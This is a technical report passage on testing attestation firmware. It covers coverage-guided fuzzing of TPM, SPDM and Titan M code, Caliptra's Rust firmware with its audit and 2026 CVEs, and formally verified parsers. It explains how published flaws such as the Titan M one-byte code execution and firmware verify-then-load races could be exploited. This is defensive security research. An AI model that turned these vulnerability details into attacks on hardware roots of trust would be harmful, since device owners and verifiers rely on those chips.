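Developers and researchers usually look for errors in attestation code by fuzzing, which means running the code on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or wrong results. Fuzzing works well for memory-safety bugs in code that the inputs reach, but much attestation code is hard to reach, and some of its worst flaws never cause a crash.

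### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Fuzzing now mostly means coverage-guided fuzzing, as slides by the French research school EURECOM (2022) explain. The developer compiles the target so that it records which parts of its code each run reaches. The fuzzer then repeats a short loop:

1. Pick an input from a stored collection, which starts with a few valid examples.
2. Mutate it, for instance by flipping bits or deleting bytes.
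3. Run the target on the result.
4. If the run reached new code, add the input to the collection. If the target crashed, save the input for a developer.

Suppose a piece of code runs only if four bytes have particular values. A random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the program checks one byte at a time, each correct byte reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. It then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in total, provided it mutates the right byte each time. If the program compares all four bytes at once, the fuzzer loses this advantage because a partly correct guess reaches no new code.

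Many memory errors don't crash the program, so fuzzers normally run with a memory checker. *Fuzzing Binaries for Memory Safety Errors with QASan* (2020) describes these checkers as a way to detect such silent faults. AddressSanitizer, the best known, places forbidden zones around objects in memory and stops the program as soon as it accesses one.

AddressSanitizer detects an overflow only when a write goes past the end of a buffer. The 2023 two-byte overwrite in VMware's virtual TPM stayed inside the command buffer, which was larger than the command, so AddressSanitizer would not have reported it. To catch the error, a tester has to put each command in a buffer of exactly the command's length.

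### Obstacles and remedies

| Obstacle | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor encrypts the firmware | Fuzz a software TPM built from the same reference code | Misses the vendor's own code |
| The chip has no debug access, so the fuzzer gets no coverage data | Run the firmware in an emulator | Somebody has to imitate the missing hardware |
| A checksum or signature check rejects mutated inputs | Disable the check in a test build | Some of the crashes cannot happen in the product |
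| The parser rejects malformed messages early | Generate messages from a grammar of the format | Misses errors outside the grammar |
| The code runs only after a correct sequence of messages | Send whole sequences and track the target's state | Runs have to be repeatable |

Coverage feedback does not help a fuzzer get past a signature or HMAC check, because a nearly correct value fails in the same way as a wrong one. A test build that accepts any value solves this, but the tester then has to work out whether an attacker could get the same input past the real check. An attacker usually can't do this with a firmware image that the manufacturer signs, but quite possibly can with messages in an encrypted SPDM session, because anyone who takes part in the key exchange knows the session's keys. The test build also leaves the check itself untested, and the Supermicro flaws were all in such a check.

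Emulators often mishandle interrupts, the signals that hardware sends to make the processor respond to an event. If an interrupt comes at the wrong time, the firmware can crash or hang before the fuzzer has tested anything. *AidFuzzer* (2025) triggers interrupts according to the firmware's state, and found eight new vulnerabilities in a test on 10 firmware projects.

*TÄMU* (2026) tests trusted applications, which are small programs that run in a device's protected environment. It avoids most of the hardware by imitating only the standard functions that these applications call. Its harness, the code that passes inputs to the target, uses the first byte of each input to choose a command and gives the parameters the types and sizes that the application expects. Tests of 30 applications found 12 vulnerabilities, including stack overflows, a heap overflow and a double free.

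### Google's Titan M

In *Attacking Titan M with Only One Byte*, Melotti, Rossi Bellom and Teuwen of Quarkslab describe the results of fuzzing Titan M both from outside the chip and in an emulator. Google has put this security chip in its Pixel phones since 2018. The researchers could read its firmware, unlike that of most TPMs, because Google publishes it unencrypted.

They could not attach a debugger. In earlier work, *2021: A Titan M Odyssey*, Rossi Bellom, Melotti and Teuwen (2021) wrote an Android program to send the chip arbitrary commands. The chip accepts some commands only before Android starts, so to send those they removed the chip from a phone and rewired all 64 of its contacts by hand.

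For the black-box test, the researchers generated messages from Google's public definitions of the format and watched the chip's return codes. On an older firmware version, this found several bugs they already knew about. On the newest version, it found two crashes, both caused by a null pointer error that Google did not consider a vulnerability. Every crash occurred within a few minutes, which suggested to the researchers that they were reaching only shallow code.

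They then ran three of the firmware's tasks on a laptop with Unicorn, a processor emulator, and AFL++, a coverage-guided fuzzer. They had to replace the functions that depend on the chip's hardware. This setup rediscovered all but one of the known bugs, missing one that involved functions it did not cover. It also found a new bug, CVE-2022-20233. They report no running time or coverage figure, so it is unclear how much of the firmware went untested.

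The new bug was in the code that reads a list of parameters for a key. The firmware used a number from the message as an index into a buffer and set the byte there to 1. It checked only the lowest byte of that number but used the whole number for the write, so the write could land far outside the buffer. The emulator detected the write because no memory was mapped at that address. If the write had hit another object in valid memory, the run would have continued normally. The researchers warn that their set-up misses many small overflows for this reason.

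Melotti and colleagues achieved code execution on Titan M using a bug that let them overwrite a single byte with a fixed value. Code execution let them read any readable address on the chip, including keys that should never leave it. The bug was exploitable because Titan M keeps its data at the same addresses after every start, so an attacker can work out in advance what each byte controls. The attack required either administrator rights on the phone or physical access to the chip's wiring, both of which a hostile owner has.

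Google's slow confirmation of the bug suggests that source review is a weak substitute for running the code, even for reviewers who know where to look. Quarkslab reported the bug on 2 March 2022 with a technical description. Two weeks later, Google's Android security team had reviewed the source code of the functions named in the report and still could not find an out-of-bounds write. Google identified the error on 29 April, after Quarkslab had demonstrated code execution, and released a fix rated critical on 5 June. It first paid $10,000, then raised the reward to $75,000 when the researchers showed they could extract keys.

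### Fuzzers for SPDM

Velozo, Ferreira and colleagues at the University of São Paulo tried to build a fuzzer that follows SPDM's message formats by adapting one for TLS, the protocol that inspired SPDM (*Fuzzing para o Protocolo TLS*, 2023). They found eight TLS fuzzers but could run only three, mainly because of poor documentation. They chose tlsfuzzer, which finished a run in 0.3 seconds, against 1.5 and 25 seconds for the other two, and whose developers listed 84 bugs found in TLS software. By publication, the adapted version could send SPDM's first request to a responder but could not yet interpret the replies, so it had found no SPDM bugs.

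A year later, the group had written spdmfuzzer, a new tool that acts as the responder to test the requester. Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, in *Aplicação da Técnica Fuzzing em Testes da Implementação de Referência do SPDM* (2024), tested only the first exchange, in which the responder lists the protocol versions it supports. The tool sent correctly structured replies with a random value in the field that gives the number of versions. The standard requires the requester to stop if a reply contains no version it supports, but when the value was 2, the requester received such a reply and went on to its next request.

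Ferreira and colleagues think this might lead to a vulnerability but do not demonstrate one. They tested an old release of openSPDM, the predecessor of libspdm, because people had already tested it thoroughly by hand and they wanted a comparison. The finding is therefore not evidence of a flaw in today's libspdm. Neither paper reports code coverage for SPDM. Still, the tool found a violation in the protocol's simplest message. It detected the violation without a crash because the researchers knew what the requester should have done.

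DMTF has its own fuzzing harnesses for libspdm, and Ferreira and colleagues note that developers ran the general-purpose fuzzers AFL and OSS-Fuzz on it. Those fuzzers have no model of the protocol's rules, so even well-made harnesses could have missed the mode switch.

OpenBMC's *Fuzzing libpldm* describes a harness for a related protocol, PLDM, which server components use for firmware updates. The first 1,024 bytes of each input control events such as whether an internal call fails. The rest is a series of packets, so one input can take the responder through many steps of an update. The harness runs with three fuzzers, and a script measures how much of the code the collected inputs cover. A harness for an attestation responder could use the same design.

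### TPM harnesses that send one command

Two public harnesses for TPM code are much simpler. The harness in Chromium (2016) creates a new TPM, starts it and sends it a single fuzzed command. *fuzz.cc*, in Debian's libtpms package, does the same and then saves and restores the TPM's state, so it also tests the save and restore code.

After start-up, a new TPM has no open sessions or loaded keys, and a single command cannot both open a session and use it. Both of the 2023 flaws that Quarkslab found need a session for parameter encryption, and the 2025 out-of-bounds read needs an HMAC key that is already in the TPM. As written, neither harness should be able to reach any of these three flaws. That may be why Chromium OS still had the 2023 bugs seven years after its developers wrote a harness for the code.

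To reach code that runs only in a certain state, *InterceptFuzz* (2026) records a sequence of messages that puts the target in that state, replays it before each test, and lets an ordinary fuzzer mutate what comes next. This works only if the replay always leads to the same state. TPMs and SPDM devices generate random keys and nonces, so a recorded session would not replay correctly unless the test build used a fixed random seed. That seed must never be used in a product because it would make the keys predictable.

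State can also change without any new code running. *Testing SSD Firmware with State Data-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) addresses this in SSDs, where some routines start only after enough blocks fill up. The fuzzer monitors internal counters and keeps any command sequence that changes them, even if coverage stays the same. In a TPM, the equivalents would be the number of open sessions and the contents of the object slots. Both methods come from work on other targets, and how many bugs they would find in TPM code is an open question.

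### Flaws that do not crash

The known flaws show where better harnesses would help and where they wouldn't.

| Flaw | Result of a test run | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| TPM overwrite, 2023 | Memory error | A memory checker, with a session open |
| TPM out-of-bounds read, 2025 | Memory error | A memory checker, with an HMAC key loaded |
| libspdm timeout, 2023 | Usually an odd timeout | A checker for undefined arithmetic |
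| Forged TPM Name, 2026 | A valid reply | A rule that a TPM vouches only for keys it holds |
| SPDM mode switch, 2023 | A working session | A rule that a session ends in the mode in which it began |
| Intel AMT login, 2017 | A successful login | A rule that a login needs the complete response |
| Titan M downgrade, 2021 | A successful update | A rule that the version never goes down |
| TPM timing leak, 2026 | A correct answer | Precise timing of many runs |

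In the Titan M downgrade, CVE-2021-1043, the chip's recovery feature accepted older firmware because Google's updates never changed the fuse values that should have blocked it. Rossi Bellom and colleagues used the downgrade to reintroduce a buffer overflow that Google had already fixed. The downgrade erases the user's secrets from the chip, which limits the harm to the phone's owner but does little to protect a verifier.

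A developer can add a rule to a harness as a check that crashes the program when the rule is broken, so the fuzzer treats a logic bug like any other crash. To catch the forged Name, the harness could keep its own list of the keys in the TPM and compare every successful reply with it. The fuzzer would still have to send several commands in the right order, and the developer would have to think of the rule. A developer who thought of the rule that an SPDM session must end in the mode in which it began would probably have checked the responder's code for it too.

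Ordinary tests with a known correct result can also catch such errors. Beihl (2026), in *[RFC] SPDM attestation E2E findings from Renode testing*, ran the full OpenBMC software on an emulated management controller with an emulated SPDM device attached, in 14 scenarios, including one in which the device had the wrong key. The proposed attestation code fetched the device's certificate and stopped before the CHALLENGE step, so the device never had to prove that it held the private key. A device with a copy of a genuine certificate would have passed. Every message was well-formed, and a fuzzer looking for crashes would have found nothing. The code was still under review, so the fix could go in before release.

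Some flaws can be detected only by analysing many outputs. *TPMScan* (2024) collected data from a wide range of TPMs and found valid signatures that leaked information about the secret number used to make them. On certain versions of Intel's firmware TPM, nine signatures were enough to compute the private key. Signatures an attacker had saved before the firmware was fixed remained just as useful afterwards.

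A crash and a silent flaw can also have the same cause. In libtpms, a key's slot could contain leftover data from an earlier hash calculation, including wrong sizes. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-3746* (2021) describes the result as an out-of-bounds access when the TPM saved its state, mainly a threat to availability. Berger fixed it by clearing the whole object before use instead of correcting the wrong sizes. The same patch closed the reverse case, the forged Name of 2026, which a narrower patch that stopped the crash might have left in place.

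### What AI systems add

Writing a harness takes a lot of skilled work. Team Atlanta, an entrant in the AIxCC contest for automated bug-finding systems, gives TLS as an example in *MLLA*. If a hand-written message generator gets one detail wrong, the fuzzer stalls at the parser. The team uses language models for part of this work.

Google (2026) had a similar problem when fuzzing the virtual devices in the QEMU emulator. It added 50 fuzz targets to the existing 18, which raised coverage per device from 26.22% to 56.50%. Random mutation still tended to get stuck in early error handlers because it did not account for each device's protocol, so Google used AI to build those protocols into the fuzzer.

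AI can also supply some of the missing rules. *AFL-ICP* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned the specifications of industrial control protocols into machine-readable grammars and used a language model to compare each program's output with the specification. It found 16 semantic and logic bugs of the kind crash-based fuzzers miss. The method should suit SPDM, which has a long specification in prose. It would probably have caught the requester that continued without a common version, but it might have missed the mode switch because SPDM 1.2.1 did not explicitly forbid it.

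The AI agents in *Chai* found flaws in certificate libraries by comparing the libraries with one another, so nobody had to write a rule for correct behavior. The CERT Coordination Center credits four Intel researchers with finding the two forged-attestation flaws in the TPM reference code, and does not mention AI.

Fixing those two flaws took far longer than an automated search does. The centre notified the first vendors on 20 April 2026, 16 weeks before publication, others in May, and Fujitsu a day after publication. AI could shorten some of this, for example by producing a test that reproduces the bug, which Google lacked for weeks in the Titan M case. It helps less with the later steps, when chip makers send firmware to computer makers, who send it to owners. If reports of firmware bugs start to arrive as quickly as *Chai*'s did for certificate libraries, fixes will probably fall further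 behind.

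## What a memory-safe language prevents: the record of Caliptra

Fuzzing finds memory-safety bugs after programmers have written them. A memory-safe language such as Rust either prevents code with such a bug from compiling or stops the program before the invalid memory access. Caliptra is probably the best public test of this approach in attestation code, because its firmware is written in Rust and its source code, an outside audit and a series of advisories are all public.

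### What Rust checks

Rust does most of its checking at compile time. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it. No reference may outlive the value. In ordinary code, these rules prevent use after free and stop two threads from changing the same data without coordination. The compiler also rejects code that treats one type of object as another or reads a variable before it has a value.

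An array index often depends on outside input, so the compiler can't check it in advance and adds a run-time check instead. If the index is too large, the program panics, meaning it stops in a controlled way. In Caliptra, a panic is a fatal error, as Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues explain in *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023), an audit report by the security company NCC Group.

If the TPM function behind the two-byte overwrite of 2023 had been written in ordinary Rust, a claimed length of 100 in a 100-byte area would have stopped the TPM instead of changing memory past the end of the command. An owner could still have crashed the TPM this way, but a stopped TPM can't sign a false attestation.

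Rust is less strict about arithmetic. By default, integer overflow causes a panic in a test build but wraps around in a release build. The same is true of a shift by 64 places, the mistake in libspdm's timeout code. Developers would notice that mistake only if a test tried such a value or if they had enabled the checks in release builds.

### Unsafe blocks and hardware registers

Firmware controls hardware by reading and writing registers at fixed addresses. The compiler can't check whether a register exists at an address, how wide it is, or whether reading it has side effects. Rust therefore requires the programmer to put the access in an unsafe block, which permits a few operations that the compiler can't verify, mainly following a raw pointer. The compiler's other checks still apply inside the block. The programmer has to make sure that the pointer leads to a valid object of the right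 type and size, and that nothing else changes the object at the wrong moment. A mistake can corrupt memory that ordinary Rust code uses elsewhere.

Kisliakov and colleagues found hundreds of unsafe blocks in Caliptra. Most used constants or tightly limited values, such as register addresses, which an attacker can't influence. One did not, and it led to the audit's only memory-corruption finding.

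Caliptra keeps a log of its measurements in an area of 1,024 bytes. Before adding an entry, the code checked that the entry would start within the area, but not that it would end there. In the auditors' example, each entry is 60 bytes long and the next one has index 17:

start = 17 × 60 = 1,020, which the check accepts

end = 1,020 + 60 = 1,080, which is 56 bytes too far

The extra bytes would land in a neighbouring log about the chip's fuses. An unsafe block had turned the start address into a one-entry array, and the code then wrote to that entry. Rust checked the index, but 0 is always valid in an array of length one. The array was in the wrong place, and only the unsafe block could have prevented that.

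The auditors rated the risk as low and did not determine what effects a corrupted fuse log would have. Caliptra's developers moved the log behind a common interface for stored data, which also let them delete some other unsafe code.

### The 2023 audit

Microsoft commissioned the audit, and two consultants spent 30 person-days on it in August and September 2023. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers version 0.9, so its results are weak evidence about code that the project added later. The consultants did not have time to review every unsafe block, so they concentrated on those that data from the mailbox or a firmware image could reach. The code may therefore have contained more memory-corruption bugs than the one they found.

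The audit produced 26 findings: none critical, two high, five medium, six low and 13 informational. By 13 October the developers had fixed 25 of them and accepted the risk of the remaining informational one.

One of the two high-risk findings was a race condition in the ROM code that verifies firmware. The ROM code hashed images on a hardware accelerator shared with the rest of the chip, and a lock was meant to prevent simultaneous use. The code read one register to check whether the lock was held and another to check who held it, but ownership could change between the two reads. The ROM code could then proceed as if it had exclusive use of the accelerator when it did not. Malicious logic elsewhere in the chip could make the accelerator hash a clean image while the ROM code loaded and ran a different, unsigned one. Supermicro's update check failed in much the same way, because there too the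 signature covered genuine content that the controller never ran.

Rust's rule about exclusive access did not prevent the race. It guarantees that only one part of the firmware uses the accelerator at a time, but it doesn't restrict the other processors on the chip, which run separate code. Rust's automatic clean-up made the race easier to exploit. Caliptra holds the lock at power-on, but the code released it after each of eight hash calculations, when the object representing the lock went out of scope. The auditors reported this separately as a medium risk. The developers fixed both problems by switching to an accelerator that the rest of the chip can't reach.

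The other high-risk finding was in the DICE Protection Environment, the part of Caliptra that derives keys and certificates for other components of the chip. It arranges their measurements in a tree. Adding a branch could change a setting on the parent, which changed the keys of existing branches. The certificate in an attestation could then contain a public key that did not match the signature. Eleven of the 26 findings were in this environment.

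One low-risk finding concerned how the firmware erases memory. DICE depends on erasing each secret, such as a key, after use, but the compiler may remove Rust's usual code for filling memory with zeros if the program never reads that memory again. The data in the cases the auditors inspected were not sensitive, and the developers switched to a library whose erasures the compiler has to keep.

Rust's guarantees also depend on the processor executing every instruction. An attacker with physical access to the chip can disturb its voltage or clock at the right moment and make it skip one, such as a check on an array index or a signature. Caliptra's ROM defends against this by adding random delays and counting function calls, but programmers have to mark each function that needs the protection. They had not marked the function that decides whether to check the firmware for rollback. Kisliakov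 and colleagues compare such defences to a game of "whack-a-mole". The defences make each attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker who keeps the device can go on trying. The auditors recommended hardware sensors, which are a better defence against an attacker who owns the device.

They found no comparable race in Caliptra's command mailbox. The mailbox hardware accepts one sender at a time, enforces the order of steps, checks the length and copies the data out before the firmware uses it. Because the hardware provides this protection, it would work equally well for firmware written in C.

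### The advisories of 2026

Since the audit, Caliptra 2.0 has added cryptographic services for the rest of the chip and a subsystem mode, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*. In that mode, a second microcontroller, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), works alongside the original Caliptra core. The MCU's firmware receives updates for the rest of the chip, as *Mjolnir* (2026) describes. Caliptra's runtime firmware now has more than 100 mailbox commands. The hardware controls access to the mailbox, but the firmware must check whether a caller may use a given command.

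Between June and August 2026 the project published five CVEs, all in versions 2.0 and 2.1.

| CVE | Cause | What the attacker needs | Affected versions | Could Rust have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | Misread return value | High privileges, during an update of MCU firmware | Runtime firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | Perhaps, with a stricter return type |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Authentication tag omits data | A way to alter encrypted data from a caller that uses the service in a certain way | Runtime firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | No |
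| CVE-2026-7328 | Missing authorization of addresses | Permission to send mailbox commands in subsystem mode | Runtime firmware 2.1.0 | Only if a special type had made the check compulsory |
| CVE-2026-11835 | Check-then-use race and an unchecked address | Control of the MCU's firmware, and unprotected memory that Caliptra reads | ROM 2.1.0–2.1.1 | Not the race; the address, with a special type |
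| CVE-2026-11836 | Debug token not tied to one device | Access to the chip maker's debug signing service | ROM 2.0.0–2.0.2 and 2.1.0–2.1.1; firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | No |

None of the five is a memory-safety bug in the Rust code.

#### The misread return value

CVE-2026-5818 affects "hitless" updates, which replace firmware while the chip keeps working. Caliptra is supposed to verify the MCU's new firmware before the MCU runs it. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) explains that the code checked a function's return value incorrectly, so an attacker could bypass the verification. The flaw scores 7.2, the highest of the five, and NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team found it, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026).

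The Rust compiler warns programmers who ignore a Result, a return type that holds either a value or an error. But here the programmer checked the returned value and misinterpreted it. The compiler can't detect that mistake when a function returns a number or a boolean, because the type doesn't specify which value means that the firmware is genuine.

OSV's database entry contains an error. Its description lists version 2.0.1 as affected, but its machine-readable range, which a program extracted from that description, lists 2.0.1 as fixed. Lutra Security's copy of the CVE record gives 2.0.2 as the first safe release in that line. A verifier that automatically set its minimum version from OSV's range would accept vulnerable firmware.

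#### The authentication tag

Caliptra encrypts data for other parts of the chip with AES-GCM, which also produces a tag that reveals later changes. The tag depends on a running state, which the hardware updates for each block of encrypted data:

new state = (old state ⊕ next block) × secret value

Here ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. If the data come in several batches, the firmware has to save the state after each one. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) reports that when the caller supplied no associated data (extra information that GCM authenticates but does not encrypt), the firmware did not save the state after the first batch. The final tag therefore left that batch out, and someone could alter the batch without changing the tag.

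The code's memory accesses were all valid and its types were correct. A test that encrypted and decrypted with the same code might well have passed if both directions left out the same blocks. Comparing the tag with one from another AES-GCM library would have exposed the error. The flaw doesn't affect the signatures on attestations, but it would matter if a chip used the service to protect its usage records.

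#### Addresses outside the program

OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) says that the firmware did not verify the internal bus addresses passed to three mailbox commands. An attacker could use this to stop Caliptra from working, and any further harm depends on how the chip maker connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip. Rust checks array bounds, but it doesn't restrict the addresses that the firmware passes to other hardware.

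Programmers can make such a check hard to forget by giving checked addresses their own type. If a function accepts only this type, code that passes it a raw number won't compile. Caliptra's developers had done this on a small scale in 2023. After auditors noticed that a check of stored addresses covered the start of an object but not its end, the developers replaced it with a type that also checks size and alignment. Rust makes this technique convenient, but programmers still have to decide which addresses need it and what counts as valid.

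CVE-2026-11835 is the worst of the five for attestation. When Caliptra updates itself, the ROM code reads the new firmware from a staging area elsewhere on the chip. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) explains that the ROM code did not check that area's address against the one the chip maker had configured. An attacker who controlled the MCU could supply an address in unprotected memory and change the firmware after the ROM code verified it but before it loaded. The chip would run the altered firmware while its attestations still contained the digest of the genuine version. Since DICE derives keys from that digest, the altered firmware would presumably get the genuine version's keys.

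This is the same kind of failure as the 2023 race condition, in which Caliptra also verified one image and ran another. The image may no longer have passed through the mailbox hardware that impressed the auditors. Version 2.1 reduced the mailbox to 16 KiB in subsystem mode, which is too small for a typical firmware image, and this is probably why the image has to be held in other memory. The code was still in Rust, but the hardware change brought back a risk that the older design had handled well.

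The score is only 5.6, partly because the attacker must first control the MCU, which is difficult for an outsider. However, CVE-2026-5818 could let altered firmware into the MCU, and a chip with version 2.1.0 of both the ROM and the runtime firmware has both flaws. An AI company that designs its own chips would probably also supply their MCU firmware, and if so, it could exploit this flaw without needing another.

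#### The debug token

An engineer needs a token from the chip maker's signing service to open the debug port of a finished chip. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes how Caliptra checked the signature on a token but not whether the token was for that device. Someone with access to the service could use approval for one chip to unlock another that trusts the same key. A fresh 384-bit challenge still prevents the reuse of old tokens. The severity score of 1.8 seems fair in most cases, because anyone who can use the service can normally get a token for the right chip. It would be too low if a regulator had to approve each unlocking, since an owner could ask for approval to unlock a broken chip and use it to unlock a working one.

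### Which chips have the affected code

CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to adopt Caliptra's hardware design and firmware without modification. People should then be able to tell from the version number whether a product has a particular flaw, which is a big improvement on the TPM reference code, with its many diverging copies. The disadvantage is that every chip with a given version has the same bugs.

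New runtime firmware fixes the firmware flaws but not those in the ROM. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists ROM 2.1.2 as unaffected, which helps only chips not yet made. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) lists ROM 2.0.3 and 2.1.2 as the corrected versions for the debug flaw. Because the race requires unprotected memory, a chip maker with the older ROM 2.1 might still be able to prevent it by blocking the MCU's access to that memory.

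There are probably few such chips so far. *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (Dark Reading, 2024) reported that Caliptra's partners expected the first chips with Caliptra to go on sale in 2026. The hardware code for version 2.1 came out only in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), and a chip usually takes more than ten months to get from design to sale. Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, offers Caliptra 1.0, which none of the five CVEs affects. ASPEED's AST2700, a new management controller for servers, also contains Caliptra, but ServeTheHome doesn't give the version. The advisories name no products, and there seems to be no public list of ROM versions by chip, so a regulator would have to ask each manufacturer.

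A rollback could reintroduce the firmware flaws. According to CHIPS Alliance's release page, the security version number goes up when necessary to address a security-critical issue, but the page lists 0 for every 2.0 and 2.1 release. Unless the company that signs the firmware chooses a higher number, a chip running 2.1.1 would still accept 2.1.0. A verifier could normally detect the rollback because each version has different measurements, but it could not rely on the measurements from a chip whose ROM has the race condition.

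### How much credit Rust deserves

Kisliakov and colleagues consider memory-safety violations the main source of vulnerabilities in embedded systems. Caliptra has had few of them. The audit found one low-risk memory error, and none of the five later CVEs was a memory error. By contrast, a single release of libspdm, which is written in C, fixed several potential buffer overflows, and the TPM reference code had three memory errors in one file.

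Rust is not the only reason for Caliptra's record. Caliptra is a new project with few inherited mistakes, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA pay people to work on it. Bryankel describes a published validation plan for every release, including formal verification by outside firms. The mailbox hardware also prevents one class of race condition. Nobody has written the same firmware in C with equal care, so there is no way to measure how many errors Rust alone prevented. Still, the bug in the measurement log suggests that Rust's contribution is large. C programmers often make the same mistake, and in Caliptra it could do harm only because it was in an unsafe block.

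The serious flaws that remain occur where the firmware interacts with other hardware or determines what to trust. They can be as damaging as a buffer overflow: the race conditions of 2023 and 2026 both allow unauthorised code into the root of trust, and the later one leaves attestations that look correct. A regulator can reasonably take the use of Rust as evidence that a malformed message is unlikely to leak a chip's keys, but not as evidence that the chip runs the firmware it reports.

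Openness also affects the count of flaws. The auditors published even their 13 informational findings, and the Caliptra project assigned a CVE number to a flaw with a score of 1.8, while libspdm's potential overflows have no CVE numbers from DMTF. Caliptra's records name the faulty function, while NVIDIA's records for DGX Spark often give little more than the component. A regulator who compared only the counts would penalise the project that disclosed the most. Caliptra's total will probably rise because AI agents can now search its code for flaws. *Mjolnir* uses such agents to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in root-of-trust firmware and hardware code, and they work best where they can read the source. Attackers can read the source too, but a verifier at least learns what each flaw does and which versions to refuse.

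### SPDM and TPM code in Rust

Francis (2026), in *[RFC v3 08/27] lib*, proposed a Rust version of the Linux kernel's SPDM library that is compatible with the existing C version. The Rust version wraps data from a device in a type called Untrusted, and the program has to validate the data before it can read them as an SPDM header. The validation includes a check that the message is long enough to contain the header, a kind of check the TPM reference code lacked in CVE-2023-1018.

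The rest of the kernel is mostly in C, so the library needs unsafe blocks where Rust and C code meet. A C caller passes an address and a length, and an unsafe block turns them into a Rust buffer. If the length is wrong, Rust enforces the wrong limit. Memory safety also doesn't ensure that authentication is correct. The patch's function for authenticating a device compiles, even though it returns 0, the code for success, without contacting anything. The function is a placeholder in an early patch of a series of 27, not a flaw in a product.

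Even a finished version would mainly protect the host from a malicious device, because the kernel acts as the requester. A separate Rust project, spdm-rs, also implements the responder, which matters more for a chip's own firmware. The project appears to descend from the Rust code that had the mode-switch flaw.

For TPMs, much of the Rust code runs on the host. The tss-esapi library lets Rust programs send commands to a TPM, but it wraps a C library, and the TPM still runs its vendor's firmware. Using Rust to fix CryptUtil.c would require rewriting the TPM firmware itself, and vendors would then have to adopt the new code in place of copies they have modified and certified over many years.

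## Formally verified parts for attestation

Rust prevents most memory errors, but its compiler doesn't check whether attestation code makes the right decisions. With formal verification, a developer states the intended behavior as a mathematical property, and a program checks a proof that the code satisfies it. People use "formally verified" for three different claims, so a regulator who sees the phrase in a product description should ask which one applies.

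- A protocol model is secure. The Tamarin proof for SPDM is an example, and it does not cover the code in a device.
- A program implements its specification. The proof covers the code itself, for every possible input.
- A bounded search found no error. A tool examined every input and path up to some limit, and there may be errors beyond it.

### Two properties of a parser

Let *s* be a function that turns a value into bytes, and *p* a parser that turns bytes back into a value. Researchers usually try to prove two things about them:

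*p*(*s*(*v*)) = *v*

if *p*(*b*₁) = *v* and *p*(*b*₂) = *v*, then *b*₁ = *b*₂

The first property means that parsing a serialized value returns that value. The second, called non-malleability, means that each value has only one valid encoding. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) compares only the bytes that the parser consumes, because other data may follow.

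CBOR, a binary format that several attestation standards use, lacks the second property in its general form. The number 5 can be encoded as the byte 05 or as the two bytes 18 05, where 18 means that the value is in the next byte. A verifier that identified records by their hashes would treat two records with the same content as different if they encoded the number differently. CBOR's deterministic form allows only the shortest encoding and a fixed order of fields, and Ramananandro and colleagues were the first to prove that this gives each data item only one encoding.

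The first property protects firmware measurements. *DICE★* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the code that writes a chip's certificates could produce the same bytes for two different firmware hashes, altered firmware could obtain a certificate that lists the genuine hash. The property rules this out because if *s*(*v*) = *s*(*w*), then *v* = *p*(*s*(*v*)) = *p*(*s*(*w*)) = *w*.

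Programmers sometimes encode two different values as the same bytes by mistake, even in memory-safe languages. *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict* (Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports this mistake in a Rust library with more than 80 million downloads. The library gave the same encoding to 1.2.0 and 1.2.128, two object identifiers of the kind certificates use to name algorithms and extensions.

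### Boot code that derives the right keys

DICE★ is a verified version of the first two stages of a DICE boot. Tao and colleagues wrote it in F★, a language in which a function's type can include a mathematical statement about its result. An automatic solver proves most of the statements, and another tool removes the proofs and outputs ordinary C.

The theorem for the first stage is that it computes

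next layer's secret = HMAC(hash(device secret), hash(next layer))

and that, when it finishes, access to the device secret is off, the stack is clear and no other lasting memory has changed. For the next stage, the theorem is that the keys and certificates are exactly those in the specification. Tao and colleagues also proved that the code never branches on a secret or uses one as a memory address, which removes the most common causes of timing leaks.

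Key derivation was the easy part, taking 533 lines of F★ compared with 16,564 for the certificate format. On a test microcontroller, the first stage of the verified program ran in 689 milliseconds, compared with 786 for a handwritten C version, and the second stage ran in 208, compared with 313. This is evidence that verification did not slow the program, but it doesn't show that verification made it faster, because the two versions used different signature algorithms. The verified program was also no larger than the C version.

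### Parsers for certificates and signed messages

EverParse, from Microsoft Research, generates parsers from a description of a message format. *EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2019) proves that the generated code is memory-safe and has both of the properties above. Microsoft uses such parsers in its operating system and cloud infrastructure, mainly for network packets. Little work of this kind has reached a mass-market product.

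*ASN1★* (Ni, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2022) applies the same approach to DER, the encoding that certificates use. Its tool outputs OCaml instead of C, so it suits a verifier's server better than a chip's firmware. *VUPER* (2026) covers UPER, another ASN.1 encoding, and proves that its parser and serializer are consistent with each other.

The 2025 work on CBOR produces both C and safe Rust code. CBOR items can contain other items, and a simple parser needs more memory for each level, so an attacker could exhaust a small chip's stack with a deeply nested message. The verified parser avoids this by storing only the number of items it still has to read. The count starts at 1, falls by one with each item read, and rises by the number of items inside it. For a list of three numbers, the count is 1, 3, 2, 1, then 0, when the message is complete.

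Ramananandro and colleagues also built a tool that reads a schema (a description of which fields a message may have) and either generates a verified parser or rejects the schema as ambiguous. They tried it on COSE, a standard for signed CBOR messages, and on the DICE Protection Environment.

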